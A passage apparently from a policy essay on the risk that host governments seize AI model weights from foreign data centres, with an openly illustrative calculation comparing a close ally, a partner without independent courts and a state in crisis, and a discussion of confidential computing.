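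IFP prefers American-run cloud services to direct sales of chips in countries that are not close allies, because the operator can check who its customers are and cut them off. It wants government support to go to places such as Brazil, Egypt and Indonesia, where American and Chinese companies are still competing, and considers the Gulf already well served. For countries worried about sovereignty, it recommends data centres on their own soil combined with confidential computing. IFP presents the resulting "jurisdictional control" as an attraction for the customer, but it also exposes developers to legal compulsion, because the host government can give orders to everyone working in the data centre. Confidential computing could help both sides if it hid the customer's data from the American operator and the weights from the host government.

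### A comparison of three hosts

A rough calculation can show which uncertainties matter most. Suppose a developer runs the same model for a year in a close ally with independent courts, in a friendly country without them, and in a state in crisis. Multiplying three numbers gives the average time for which the host would have a valuable copy:

- the chance that the government demands the weights during the year, openly or secretly;
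- the chance that the demand yields usable weights;
- the number of months for which they stay valuable.

All the numbers below are illustrative. They are guesses, with a plausible range in brackets, and no data exist to check them.

| Host | Chance of a demand | Chance that it works | Months of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close ally | 1% (0.2–5%) | 20% (5–60%) | 12 (6–18) |
| Partner without independent courts | 5% (1–20%) | 40% (5–60%) | 12 (6–18) |
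| State in crisis | 30% (10–60%) | 30% (5–60%) | 12 (6–18) |

The ally's demand is less likely to work because the developer can probably contest it in court. The partner can order the operator to cooperate secretly and give its own engineers months with the machines. In the crisis, soldiers may cut the power, which would erase the weights from memory. The range for whether a demand works is the same everywhere because it depends largely on the developer's technical protection, and the months of value are the same because the model is the same.

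For the ally, the central guesses give an average of 1% × 20% × 12 months = 0.024 months, or about 0.7 days. The ally would have no copy in most years and, very occasionally, would have one for a year. The next table gives the central results, followed by the results of varying one assumption at a time across its range.

| Average days with a valuable copy, per year of hosting | Close ally | Partner without independent courts | State in crisis |
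|---|---|---|---|
| Central guesses | 0.7 | 7 | 32 |
| Changing the chance of a demand | 0.1–3.6 | 1.4–29 | 11–65 |
| Changing the chance that it works | 0.2–2.2 | 0.9–11 | 5–65 |
| Changing the months of value | 0.4–1.1 | 3.6–11 | 16–49 |

For the ally and the partner, the chance of a demand changes the result most, by factors of 25 and 20 respectively, but it is also the number with the poorest evidence. In the crisis, a demand is already fairly likely, so the result depends more on whether the demand works. How fast models age matters least in all three places, although it features prominently in arguments that the risk is small. Someone could get a different order by choosing different ranges, but only by assuming that a model's useful life is far more uncertain than the behaviour of governments.

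A country can also change category while it hosts the machines. A 1% chance that a close ally falls into crisis during the year would raise its figure from 0.7 days to about 1. Which countries count as close allies also depends on the developer's home country. A French developer might include the United States, but the US government's treatment of Anthropic in 2026 is a reason to choose a number towards the top of the range.

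The calculation counts every day of possession as equally harmful, but possession of a model that can break into power stations is worse than possession of one that can only write letters. A developer should therefore multiply the result by its own estimate of the damage. For the most dangerous models, even the ally's figure may be too high to accept.

A developer has little influence over whether a government demands the weights, but a lot over whether the demand succeeds. If better protection cut the partner's chance of success from 40% to 5%, the average would fall from 7 days to 0.9, close to the ally's figure with ordinary protection. The same protection would still leave an average of about 5 days in the state in crisis. The developer should therefore erase the weights there at the first sign of serious trouble, while doing so is still lawful and safe for the staff.
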